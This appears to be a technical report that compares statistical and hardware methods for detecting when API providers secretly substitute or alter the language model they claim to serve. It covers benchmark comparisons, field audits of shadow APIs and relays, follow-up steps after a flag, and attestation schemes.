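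The 2025 study applied TinyChange to five models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, producing 290 altered copies. It compared LT with MET and with a simple benchmark test. The benchmark test uses 100 abstract algebra questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam for language models, and compares how often the original and the copy answer each question correctly. Every test drew ten replies per prompt from the original and ten from the copy. The researchers ran 1,000 comparisons for each copy, and another 1,000 of the original against itself to measure how much results vary when the model hasn't changed.

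LT had an average AUROC of 0.915, the MMLU subset 0.878 and MET 0.670. The 95% intervals for LT (0.864 to 0.958) and the MMLU subset (0.802 to 0.944) overlap substantially, so LT's lead over the MMLU subset is uncertain. LT is clearly the cheapest, since hourly monitoring for a year would cost $0.14 with LT, $146 with MET and $332 with the MMLU subset. DailyBench, an earlier project that ran a broader benchmark on five models four times a day, stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

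The tests also differ more on the smallest changes than their averages indicate. MET reached an AUROC of 0.9 only when about half of the model's weights were removed, whereas the MMLU subset needed one in 16 removed and LT needed one in 1,000 or fewer. The tests differed much less on LoRA updates because none of them did well.

In 2026, Chauvin and colleagues tested B3IT on a wider version of TinyChange, with nine models, up to 4,096 steps of fine-tuning and much fainter noise. They tried many settings for each competing test, including versions of MET and the MMLU subset at temperature 0, and gave every test 50 reference replies per prompt. B3IT reached an AUROC of 0.9 at $2.20 a year. MET reached 0.61 at that price and needed $67 a year to reach 0.88. No other text-only test reached 0.9 at any price they tried. LT scored higher than B3IT, but it needs logprobs.

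The annual costs of $0.14 for LT and $2.20 for B3IT cover different amounts of sampling, so they don't show that logprobs make monitoring 16 times cheaper. The token counts in the 2025 study imply that $0.14 pays for one LT call an hour, whereas $2.20 pays for all 15 of B3IT's hourly calls. If LT also collected a full new sample every hour, its ten calls an hour would cost about $1.40 a year, and most of the gap would disappear. The AUROC figures of 0.915 and 0.9 aren't comparable either, because the two versions of the benchmark contain different models and different sizes of change.

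The researchers chose B3IT's settings (5 prompts with 3 calls each) after testing various combinations on TinyChange, which may slightly inflate its results. They tuned the competing methods on the same benchmark, though, so the comparison is reasonably fair. A bigger caveat is that the laboratory AUROC doesn't reflect B3IT's failures on live endpoints, where it often finds too few border inputs to run at full strength. All nine laboratory models had plenty, from 105 to 1,182 among 20,000 candidates.

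MET was well behind the MMLU subset in the 2025 study, but in 2026 its temperature-0 version was the best of B3IT's text-only rivals. This is probably because an unchanged model at temperature 0 gives nearly the same reply every time, so a small change that alters one token stands out. At temperature 1, random sampling hides such a change. The 2025 result understates how well MET can detect changes because nobody had yet adapted it to that task.

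### RUT against MET on ordinary prompts

Zhu and colleagues gave RUT and MET 100 calls each, spread over 100 WildChat prompts for RUT and 10 for MET, with the same temperature and length limit. They simulated a provider that sends between 0% and 100% of its requests to an altered model, and measured power at each substitution rate over 500 trials. They reported the area under the power curve, which is the average power over all substitution rates. An uninformative test with a 5% false-alarm rate would score 0.05, and a test that never detected substitution below a rate of 60% but always detected it above that rate would score 0.4.

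| Altered model | RUT | MET |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 9B, 4-bit | 0.392 | 0.214 |
| Gemma-2 9B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.043 |
| Llama-3.2 3B, 4-bit | 0.642 | 0.625 |
| Llama-3.2 3B, 8-bit | 0.132 | 0.158 |
| Mistral 7B, 4-bit | 0.586 | 0.500 |
| Mistral 7B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.090 |

RUT's clearest win was on the 4-bit Gemma model. The two tests were close on the 4-bit Llama model, and both were almost useless against the 8-bit copies of Gemma and Mistral. Results on programming and mathematics prompts were similar. Excluding the 8-bit Gemma and Mistral copies, RUT led in six of the eight comparisons on these prompts by the published figures, although the paper's text gives seven. RUT trailed on programming prompts with 4-bit Gemma and 8-bit Llama.

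Zhu and colleagues' comparison puts MET at a disadvantage because they ran it on characters, the version for auditors who see only text. RUT requires a local copy of the model, so any auditor who can run it also has the tokenizer and could run the token version of MET. Gao and colleagues found the token version far more powerful on Llama-3 8B. RUT might still have beaten the token version, but probably by a smaller margin.

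The performance of a third test in the study depended heavily on the kind of change. This test pools the log-rank scores of all the endpoint's replies, does the same for the local replies, and compares the two pools with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard check on whether two samples have the same distribution. The third test scored 0.017 against the 4-bit Gemma copy, worse than flagging endpoints at random. When the provider secretly added a system prompt that disables safety rules, it scored 0.854 to 0.873, beating MET (0.753 to 0.816) in all six cases and coming close to RUT (0.858 to 0.895).

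The pooled test detects quantised models poorly partly because its threshold is too high. On identical weights running on two kinds of chip, it flagged at most 0.4% of trials, although its nominal false-alarm rate was 5%. Both pools contain replies to the same prompts, so they probably resemble each other more than the standard threshold allows for. The test can therefore still detect large changes but misses small ones. RUT avoids the problem because it ranks each reply only among replies to the same prompt.

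RUT also performed best on fine-tuned models and when one of five open models fully replaced another. On live endpoints, where nobody knows the right answer, RUT and MET mostly agreed. Both rejected Nebius's and Novita's Llama endpoints in at least 94% of trials.

### IRIS, FLIPS, MET and RUT on random strings

Zhang and colleagues compared four methods on six sizes of Qwen3, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. They paired each size, as the claimed model, with each of the others as its substitute, which gave 30 pairs. All four methods used the same prompt, a request for sixteen random bits, so none was tested on natural conversations.

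With eight calls and every request diverted, FLIPS had an AUROC of 0.9999, MET 0.993 and RUT 0.726. IRIS verifies models in this family at about 0.99, so FLIPS, MET and IRIS are practically tied on full substitution. FLIPS and IRIS are also practically tied at naming the model, with accuracies of 99.9% and 99.8% from eight replies. The study reports an AUROC of 0.111 for MET with a single call, but MET can't work with only one call.

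The differences are larger when the provider diverts only a fifth of the requests. IRIS reached 0.902 with 8 calls and 0.995 with 32, while RUT reached 0.575 and 0.631. Zhang and colleagues give no figures for MET or FLIPS here because they regard both as unable to audit partial substitution. However, MET runs on mixed replies without modification, though with less power, and Zhu and colleagues ran it that way at every substitution rate.

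RUT was also far from its intended use, which involves many different prompts and long, varied text. Its score depends on how often a reply departs from the model's most likely token, so it can take only a few values when the prompt is one repeated request for bits. The result of 0.631 shows that RUT is a poor test for random strings, but it is much weaker evidence of how RUT would do with 32 ordinary prompts.

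The study's other main result compares two ways of setting the number of calls IRIS makes. With an average budget of about nine calls per pair, IRIS met its reliability target for 87% of pairs when a pilot run set the number for each pair, and for 73% when every pair got the same number. The study left the other methods out of this comparison because they have no procedure for choosing a budget.

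The gain comes from using the pilot to move calls from easy pairs of models to hard ones. Suppose, as a made-up example, that the error for one pair falls as exp(−m) after m calls, and the error for a harder pair falls as exp(−0.2m). To get below 5%, the first pair needs 3 calls and the second needs 15, an average of 9. If each pair gets 9 calls, the easy pair has 6 more than it needs, while the hard pair still has an error of 17%. An auditor who checks one model against one suspected substitute can't save calls this way, but still learns beforehand how many to make.

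### KBF and four rivals under six set-ups

Fang and colleagues tested detection as well as false alarms under their six set-ups. They ran each method on the 30 honest trials and on 60 substituted ones, made up of the same ten substitutions under each set-up. The substitute was always in the same price tier as the claimed model or a cheaper one. Besides MET, LLMmap and IRIS, the competing methods included ZeroPrint, which measures how much a model's replies change when the auditor slightly alters the prompt.

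| Method | Substituted endpoints flagged (of 60) | Honest endpoints flagged (of 30) | Difference in flag rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| KBF | 60 | 0 | 100 points |
| IRIS | 48 | 6 | 60 points |
| LLMmap | 46 | 19 | 13 points |
| MET | 60 | 29 | 3 points |
| ZeroPrint | 45 | 23 | −2 points |

MET matches KBF in the first column but does very poorly in the last, because it flagged almost every endpoint. ZeroPrint flagged honest endpoints slightly more often than substituted ones. IRIS is a clear second. It detected eight of the ten substitutions under every set-up, which suggests that it could not distinguish two of the model pairs at any setting.

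MET needs matching settings, so it was unlikely to do well in this comparison. It flagged four of five honest endpoints even in the plainest set-up, with no role prompt and a temperature of 0. In the separate test of 16 models against themselves, it flagged only one. A relay's customer who knows the temperature and system prompt would be closer to the conditions of the second test than the first.

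The substitutions also favored KBF. All ten replaced the claimed model on every request, which is the case KBF detects best, and none used a cheaper copy of the same weights, which it mostly can't detect. The 60 trials repeat the same ten pairs six times, so they aren't 60 separate pieces of evidence.

### API-TAIL, RUT and MET on partial substitution

*API-TAIL* sets the hardest task of the six studies. A provider diverts one request in ten to a close relative of the claimed model, the auditor has 200 calls, and the test must accept every configuration on a list of legitimate ones. All methods used the same collection of replies, and their thresholds were set on the same list by the same rule. The TokenRhythm researchers fixed the thresholds before they scored any reply from a commercial endpoint, so they couldn't adjust them to improve the result.

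On short replies, API-TAIL's power was 33% for Qwen3.8-27B and 89% for Gemma-4-31B. RUT and MET had zero power on both. Their false-alarm rates on honest endpoints were at most 0.5%, so their thresholds were too high to detect a 10% substitution. Three cruder tests, which counted replies with unusual likelihood, log-rank or entropy without first fitting a temperature, reached at most 13% power, on long Gemma replies. The study has no results for RUT or MET on long replies.

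The zeros were almost inevitable because a legitimate change can raise the RUT statistic ω² far more than a 10% substitution can. With 200 calls, a 10% substitution can raise its average to about 0.83 at most. If a legitimate change, such as a higher temperature, tilts every rank upwards so that the chance of a rank below x is x² instead of x, the average rank rises from 0.5 to 0.67 and ω² averages about 6.8. If that setting is on the list, the threshold has to be above 6.8, and no 10% substitution will come near it.

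API-TAIL removes most of such a shift by fitting the temperature before it starts counting. But the list included temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0, even though the auditor had requested 0.5 and the researchers had already set aside endpoints that ignored the request. An auditor who makes the same check could drop those temperatures from the list, which would lower the thresholds of RUT and MET more than that of API-TAIL. RUT and MET might still improve only a little, because the list would still contain penalties and a default system prompt, which also shift every reply.

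The researchers checked whether MET had performed poorly because it had only two replies per prompt. In a separate test on Qwen, they gave it ten per prompt from each side, as in the original method, which raised the number of same-side pairs from 100 to 900 per side. This test also used a temperature of 1, 50-token replies and a shorter list of 11 configurations. MET still had zero power against two substitutes, one of them from a different family, at substitution rates up to 25%.

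### The results side by side

The scores in the last column are comparable only within a row.

| Study | What the tests had to detect | Calls to the endpoint per audit | Reference replies per audit | Measure | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chauvin and colleagues, 2025 | Small changes to 5 open models | LT 10, MET 250, MMLU subset 1,000 | Same as the calls | AUROC, and price of one call per prompt each hour for a year | LT 0.915, $0.14; MMLU subset 0.878, $332; MET 0.670, $146 |
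| Chauvin and colleagues, 2026 | Small changes to 9 open models | B3IT 15; rivals varied | 50 per prompt, reusable | AUROC, and yearly price of hourly monitoring | B3IT 0.9, $2.20; MET at temperature 0 0.61, $2.20, or 0.88, $67 |
| Zhu and colleagues | 4-bit Gemma-2 9B, on 0 to 100% of requests | 100 | RUT 10,000 local, MET 100 | Average power over all substitution rates | RUT 0.392, MET 0.214 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Another size of Qwen3, on 20% of requests | 32 | Training replies for IRIS, local replies for RUT | AUROC | IRIS 0.995, RUT 0.631 |
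| Fang and colleagues | A different model on every request, under six set-ups | Differs by method | Differs by method | Substituted and honest endpoints flagged | KBF 60 of 60 and 0 of 30; IRIS 48 and 6; MET 60 and 29 |
| *API-TAIL* | A close relative on 10% of requests, short replies | 200 | RUT 20,000 local, MET 200 local, API-TAIL none beyond its calibration set | Power, with a threshold that covers all listed configurations | API-TAIL 33% (Qwen) and 89% (Gemma); RUT and MET 0% |

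### Why the order changes

All six studies tested MET, so its results help show how much the set-up matters. With eight calls, it separated different sizes of Qwen3 almost perfectly. With 250 calls, it averaged 0.670 on TinyChange, where many of the copies are nearly identical to the original. It flagged all of Fang and colleagues' substitutions but also nearly all of their honest endpoints, and it flagged almost nothing in *API-TAIL*. The studies used much the same statistic but differed in the size of the change, the share of requests affected and how the researchers set the threshold.

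None of the six studies tested KBF or API-TAIL on TinyChange, or LT or B3IT on Fang and colleagues' six set-ups. KBF and API-TAIL would probably miss most of the small changes, because they were designed to ignore them. LT and B3IT would probably flag many of the honest endpoints, because a role prompt changes the probabilities of the first token. Each team chose a task that suits its own method, and that choice largely determines which method wins.

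The ranking of methods also depends on the share of requests diverted, which a single average can hide. Zhu and colleagues' measure gives equal weight to every substitution rate from 0 to 100%, so RUT's score of 0.392 on the 4-bit Gemma copy could come from high power at rates above 60% and almost none below. A provider who wanted to avoid detection would choose a low rate, where the measure is least informative. Only *API-TAIL* and the IRIS study compare methods at a stated low rate, and in both the best method counts or scores unusual individual replies.

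Researchers who compare a new method with existing ones also tend to run the existing ones in forms their designers wouldn't have chosen. One study had RUT score random bits, another applied it to a composite null, and a third ran MET without its tokens. Sometimes this is a fair test, since an auditor might face the same situation. But an existing method may score low because it got a few hours of adaptation while the new one got months of work. MET improved once Chauvin and colleagues tuned it for temperature 0, which suggests how much adaptation can matter.

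### Comparisons by people without a method to promote

The closest to an outside comparison is an April 2025 study by Cai and colleagues, who re-implemented several detection techniques and compared them. Zhu and colleagues cite it as evidence that fingerprints are weak against quantised copies and that asking a model to identify itself doesn't reveal its size, version or precision. The study doesn't cover LT, B3IT, KBF, IRIS or API-TAIL, which appeared later.

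Comparisons between the losing methods provide some indirect evidence. Fang and colleagues had a stake in KBF but no obvious stake in whether IRIS beat LLMmap, and IRIS won comfortably. Zhang and colleagues had no stake in whether MET beat RUT. MET did far better on their random strings, whereas Zhu and colleagues usually found RUT ahead on conversations. This supports the view that RUT's advantage is limited to ordinary prompts and small changes.

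Tests run by the developers of a rival method are most useful for checking false-alarm rates. IRIS raised 4 false alarms in Fang and colleagues' 16-model test, which is hard to reconcile with the 1.7% average that Zhang and colleagues reported. A true rate of 1.7% would produce that many only about once in 8,000 attempts. The cause may be the way Fang and colleagues adapted IRIS, or a small calibration sample. Either way, a first-time user of IRIS is in Fang and colleagues' position, so their result is the more realistic forecast of the false-alarm rate that user would see.

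All six studies have public code, and TinyChange is also public. Before paying for calls to the suspect endpoint, an auditor who has the claimed model's weights can therefore run a small comparison on that model, using an 8-bit copy or a cheaper related model as the substitute and a few legitimate set-ups of the claimed model as controls.

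## What a flagged endpoint proves

A flag means that an endpoint's replies to certain prompts, on certain dates, differed from the reference by more than the test's threshold. It does not show why they differed, whether anyone meant to deceive, or whether the replies got worse.

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) audited shadow APIs. These services resell access to closed models such as GPT-5 without documenting where requests go, often in countries where the developer doesn't sell access. The researchers found 187 academic papers that relied on them. They reported a difference when a shadow API's accuracy or text didn't match the official endpoint's, but reported evidence of substitution only when a fingerprint matched a specific other model. Even then, they made no claim about the operator's intent.

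They also found that a different model isn't always noticeably worse. One service's GPT-4o-mini had the fingerprint of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. In the researchers' direct tests, Qwen2.5-7B answered 42.9% of the hard science questions in GPQA correctly, against 44.6% for the real GPT-4o-mini, so a customer with science questions might never notice the swap. The gap was larger on AIME, a mathematics competition, where Qwen2.5-7B scored 3.3% and GPT-4o-mini scored 14.4%.

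The probability that a flagged endpoint serves a substitute depends on how common substitution is. Suppose that 10 of 100 endpoints serve a substitute, and that an audit has 80% power and a 5% false-alarm rate. On average, it flags 8 of those 10 endpoints and 4.5 of the other 90, so more than a third of its flags are false.

### What field audits have found

Researchers have run most of the methods in this report on commercial endpoints. They counted different things, so the flagged shares can't be ranked.

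| Method and date | Sample | Reference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MET, summer 2024 | 31 Llama endpoints | Local copies of Meta's weights | 11 flagged (35%) |
| LT, more than four months in 2025 | 189 endpoints from 10 providers | The same endpoint a day earlier | 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints |
| B3IT, 23 days around January 2026 | 53 endpoints | The same endpoint at the start | 8 changed (15%) |
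| LLMmap, study published in 2026 | 24 endpoints at 3 shadow APIs | Library of known models | 11 failed (45.8%) |
| KBF, 2026 | 28 endpoints on 6 relays | Official endpoints | 7 flagged (25%) |
| IRIS, 2026 | 15 pairs of providers of one open model | Each other | 14 pairs told apart |

Only one of these flags has a confirmed cause. Chauvin and colleagues used B3IT to find that an endpoint sold by Together AI as Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 had changed. According to the company's changelog for 29 January, it had redirected requests to Ministral-3-14B, an entirely different model with about twice as many parameters. Although Together AI had announced the substitution, customers who had not read the changelog would still have had good reason to want to know about it.

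The LT audit shows how hard it is to explain a change when there is no changelog. Chauvin and colleagues sent hourly requests and collected 1.7 million responses. They found 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year, but the rate varied from 2.2 at Fireworks to none at OpenAI, where they monitored 19 endpoints. Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected models with public weights, which customers might expect to be the most stable. At least one of the 37 was probably harmless. On a Chutes endpoint, the returned tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, which suggests a superficial change in the tokenizer.

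B3IT detected 8 changes in 23 days, or about 2.4 per endpoint per year, nearly three times LT's rate. The LT monitor reported only large shifts, and the two studies followed different endpoints, so the higher rate doesn't mean that providers had become less stable.

An outdated prompt template can also explain a large difference. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) tested five providers of Llama 3.1 8B. It first measured how far local copies with known alterations, including 8-bit and 4-bit weights, differed from the 16-bit model. SiliconFlow's endpoint differed about as much as the 8-bit copy, matching its advertised precision. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more. But Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older chat template with an older system prompt, which probably accounts for much of their difference.

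The IRIS result shows why the choice of reference needs care. Six providers make fifteen pairs, and if only one of those pairs was indistinguishable, an auditor who picked any of the six as the reference would have flagged at least four of the other five. Zhang and colleagues, who designed IRIS, attribute the differences to precision and low-level software.

Shadow APIs provide the strongest evidence of outright substitution, but that evidence is weaker than the 45.8% failure rate suggests. Only six of the 11 failures fit a motive of saving money. Two services' GPT-5 endpoints resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model, and two services' DeepSeek-Reasoner endpoints resembled the non-reasoning version. The other two of the six were the GPT-4o-mini endpoint described above and a DeepSeek-Chat endpoint that resembled Gemma-2-9B.

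The remaining five are harder to explain as fraud. LLMmap matched one GPT-5-mini endpoint to GPT-5 and one GPT-4o-mini endpoint to GPT-4o, in both cases a more expensive model than the customer ordered. Two endpoints sold as Gemini 2.0 Flash matched the newer 2.5 Flash, and one sold as DeepSeek-Chat matched an earlier release of the same model. LLMmap may have confused closely related models.

How much an LLMmap failure proves depends heavily on the test's false-alarm rate, which was 3% in a controlled test by the shadow-API researchers and 5 in 16 in Fang and colleagues' test. At the lower rate, 24 honest endpoints would produce less than one false failure on average. At the higher rate, they would produce 11 or more about one time in ten. Two results favour the lower rate. LLMmap correctly named all eight official endpoints, and MET, given competition mathematics questions, rejected ten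 of the 11 endpoints that failed LLMmap and only one other. The replies of those ten almost certainly differed from the official ones, but LLMmap's identification of the models behind them is less certain.

Fang and colleagues audited relays with KBF and flagged seven endpoints, six of them for Claude models. Two flags were close to the threshold, and even 28 honest endpoints could produce one or two false alarms. The clearest case was a relay whose Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 endpoints disagreed with the reference on 48% and 44% of the questions. Its GPT-5.4 endpoint disagreed on 1.6%, the same as the reference's own rate. A fault or hidden prompt across the whole relay would probably have affected GPT-5.4 too, so the Claude endpoints were most likely serving a different model.

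Price provides some further evidence of motive. Seven relays sold both Claude models, Opus and Sonnet, at a low and a higher price. KBF flagged the cheaper Opus at five of the seven relays and the more expensive Opus at one. It flagged the cheaper Sonnet at two and the more expensive Sonnet at one. Fang and colleagues still treat KBF as a screening method and draw no conclusion about what caused the flags.

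### Why a pass is not proof of honesty

A pass is close to useless in an audit report that doesn't state the test's power against the substitution the auditor is worried about, because a test with low power will usually pass an endpoint that makes that substitution. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 20% chance that a relay diverts a tenth of its requests. IRIS with 80 calls and a 5% false-alarm rate has about 30% power to detect this, so a pass lowers the auditor's estimate only to about 16%. A test with 95% power at the same false-alarm rate would lower it to about 1%.

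Passing on one kind of prompt is also weak evidence about other kinds. In the shadow-API study, LLMmap correctly identified Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three services, and MET accepted all three on the mathematics questions. But on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, the same endpoints scored about 37%, against 84% for Google's own. On a legal benchmark they scored at least 40 points lower than Google's. Zhang and colleagues could not establish why. MET rejected all three endpoints when the prompts were harmful requests, so an auditor who had used only mathematics questions would have missed the problem.

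A result also applies only to the time of the audit. Four of the 17 shadow APIs in that study had closed by the time the researchers finished writing. If a relay changes its upstream supplier after passing an audit, the result no longer applies to it.

A dishonest relay can also try to evade the audit by sending recognisable test prompts to the real model, or by training a cheap model to imitate the expensive one's fingerprint. Zhang and colleagues, who designed IRIS, cite an imitation attack called GhostPrint.

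### Following up a flag

An auditor should save every prompt, reply and timestamp, then repeat the audit on another day with fresh prompts, ideally from a second account, which may reach a different server if the provider uses sticky routing. If the second audit passes, the first flag may still have been right, because the provider may have repaired a fault in between. The auditor should decide in advance how many repeats to run and how many must fail, to avoid testing until the result looks convenient.

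The next step is to rule out differences in formatting and settings, starting with stray spaces, token counts, temperature and penalties. If the weights are public, the auditor can run a local copy with an older template, a default system prompt or 8-bit weights and see whether any of these reproduces the difference. Karvonen and colleagues' comparison with known alterations is a good model because it shows how large a difference is, for example "about as different as an 8-bit copy".

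A second test is most useful if it relies on a different signal. In the example of 100 endpoints, a second test with the same error rates would confirm 6.4 of the 8 true flags and 0.2 of the 4.5 false ones. But this assumes that the two tests' errors are unrelated. If both tests compare the wording of ordinary replies, they will probably both flag an honest endpoint that has a hidden system prompt.

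KBF and MET make a better pair, since the answers to KBF's factual questions usually stay the same when the prompt or temperature changes. If MET flags a relay and KBF does not, a hidden prompt, a changed setting or compressed weights is more likely than a different model. If both flag it, a different model is the most likely explanation, and the auditor can then use IRIS or LLMmap to try to identify it.

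Changelogs are worth reading before contacting the provider. A monitor such as B3IT gives an approximate date for the change, which narrows the search to a few entries. Other companies' changelogs may help too. Chauvin and colleagues saw DeepSeek-V3-0324 change at Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud, and suspected a link to Together AI's announcement on 23 January that it was redirecting that model to DeepSeek-V3.1.

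The auditor should contact the provider last. The shadow-API researchers did not contact the services during their audit because doing so could have changed how the endpoints behaved. Providers may also disclose little. When Chauvin and colleagues asked four providers about suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. A narrow question, such as which precision and template the endpoint used on a given date, may work better than asking whether the model changed.

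### The case against software-only audits

In the abstract of their 2025 conference paper, Cai and colleagues call software-only auditing methods "fundamentally unreliable" because text tests need many queries and miss subtle substitutions, and the randomness of real servers defeats tests based on logprobs. They conclude that customers need trusted hardware. In an earlier, milder version of the paper, they called logprobs the strongest software signal, though not accurate enough and too often unavailable.

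Experiments by Cai and colleagues support the first reason when the substitute is an 8-bit copy of the original model. They trained classifiers on 10,000 replies from each version of four models to tell the original from the copy. Accuracy was between 48% and 52%, no better than guessing. They then ran MET on 70-billion-parameter Llama models, with 8-bit copies writing some of the replies. When the 8-bit copy wrote 20% of them, MET flagged the mixture about as often as it would flag an honest endpoint.

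Both experiments used compressed copies of the claimed model, which the newer tests KBF and API-TAIL also mostly miss. But these tests do much better when the substitute is a different model, and API-TAIL can usually detect a cheaper model from the same family even when it answers only a tenth of the requests.

The number of queries need not be large either, at least in theory. Zhang and colleagues prove that if a substitute's replies are atypical with probability q, an auditor who flags any atypical reply needs about

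m = ln(1/δ) / (εq)

calls, where δ is the acceptable chance of missing the substitution. If q is 70%, the substitution rate ε is 10% and δ is 20%, m is 23. The difficulty moves to the reference. To keep false alarms below 5% over 23 calls, the claimed model must produce atypical replies less than about 0.2% of the time. An auditor would need roughly 1,400 reference replies with no atypical ones among them to be 95% confident of that.

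IRIS tolerates a few atypical replies, which reduces its power. On 17 commercial models, the typical pair needed only about 32 calls to nearly separate a 10% substitution from honest service by AUROC. But the audit also has to limit false alarms, so its power was only 30% even with 80 calls. Cai and colleagues' pessimism is therefore still justified for substitution rates of 10% or less, unless the auditor can make several hundred calls or collect a large reference sample.

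Their second reason treats two kinds of noise as one. Cai and colleagues found that the same model's logprobs differed between versions of serving software and between chips, even in the first few tokens. Part of that difference is random, and LT averages most of it away. The rest is a fixed difference between two set-ups, which averaging cannot remove.

LT compares an endpoint with its own past, which avoids the fixed part of the noise. So Cai and colleagues are wrong that noise defeats logprob tests of whether an endpoint has changed. Their objection is stronger when the auditor compares a provider's logprobs with those of a local copy, because either different software or slightly altered weights could cause a small gap. A completely different model would usually produce a much larger gap.

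Neither averaging nor a better statistic helps if the provider recognises the test, and a provider may sometimes recognise even disguised prompts. This is the best argument for asking providers to supply evidence themselves.

### What a cooperating provider can prove

Hardware attestation lets a customer check which software and weights a server has loaded. The provider runs the model inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of the processor that the machine's owner cannot inspect or alter. The chip computes a hash, or short digital fingerprint, of what it has loaded and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built in. The customer verifies the signature and compares the hash with the expected one, but must still trust the chip's manufacturer. The provider needs recent chips, such as Nvidia's Hopper or Blackwell generations, and has to offer an attestation service, use open-source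 serving software and give customers a way to check the hash of the weights. For a closed model, customers would have to trust a hash published by the developer. A reseller can't attest to a model that runs on someone else's machines, so it would have to pass on the developer's attestation. Cai and colleagues measured the slowdown with Llama 3 8B on one Nvidia H100. Throughput fell by 15% with one request at a time but by only 3% with 64 at once, which is closer to how a commercial provider works.

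Token-DiFR needs no special hardware, but the weights must be public, and the provider must publish its sampling code and accept a seed with each request. Many serving programs choose a token by adding random noise to each logit and taking the highest total. If the customer sets the seed that generates the noise, anyone with the weights can recompute which token should have won. Suppose the totals are 5.4 for "cat" and 5.3 for "dog", and the provider returned "dog". A gap of 0.1 could be a rounding error, but a gap of 3 would be suspicious. Karvonen and colleagues found that over 98% of tokens matched exactly when the provider was honest, and that about 300 tokens were enough to detect a 4-bit copy almost perfectly. At temperature 0 there is no noise to reproduce, so a customer can run the check without the provider's help, but a dishonest provider could then serve the correct model only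 at temperature 0.

A related method, Activation-DiFR, requires more from the provider, which has to modify its serving software to send a compressed record of the model's internal state with each reply. The customer compares this with the record from a local copy of the model. Two tokens were enough to detect a 4-bit copy. But the record shows only that the right model processed the text, so a provider could write the reply with a cheap model and then run the right one over it. Karvonen and colleagues argue that this would cost the provider as much as honest service, but they also note that models typically process a finished text three to five times faster than they generate one, so the provider could still save money.
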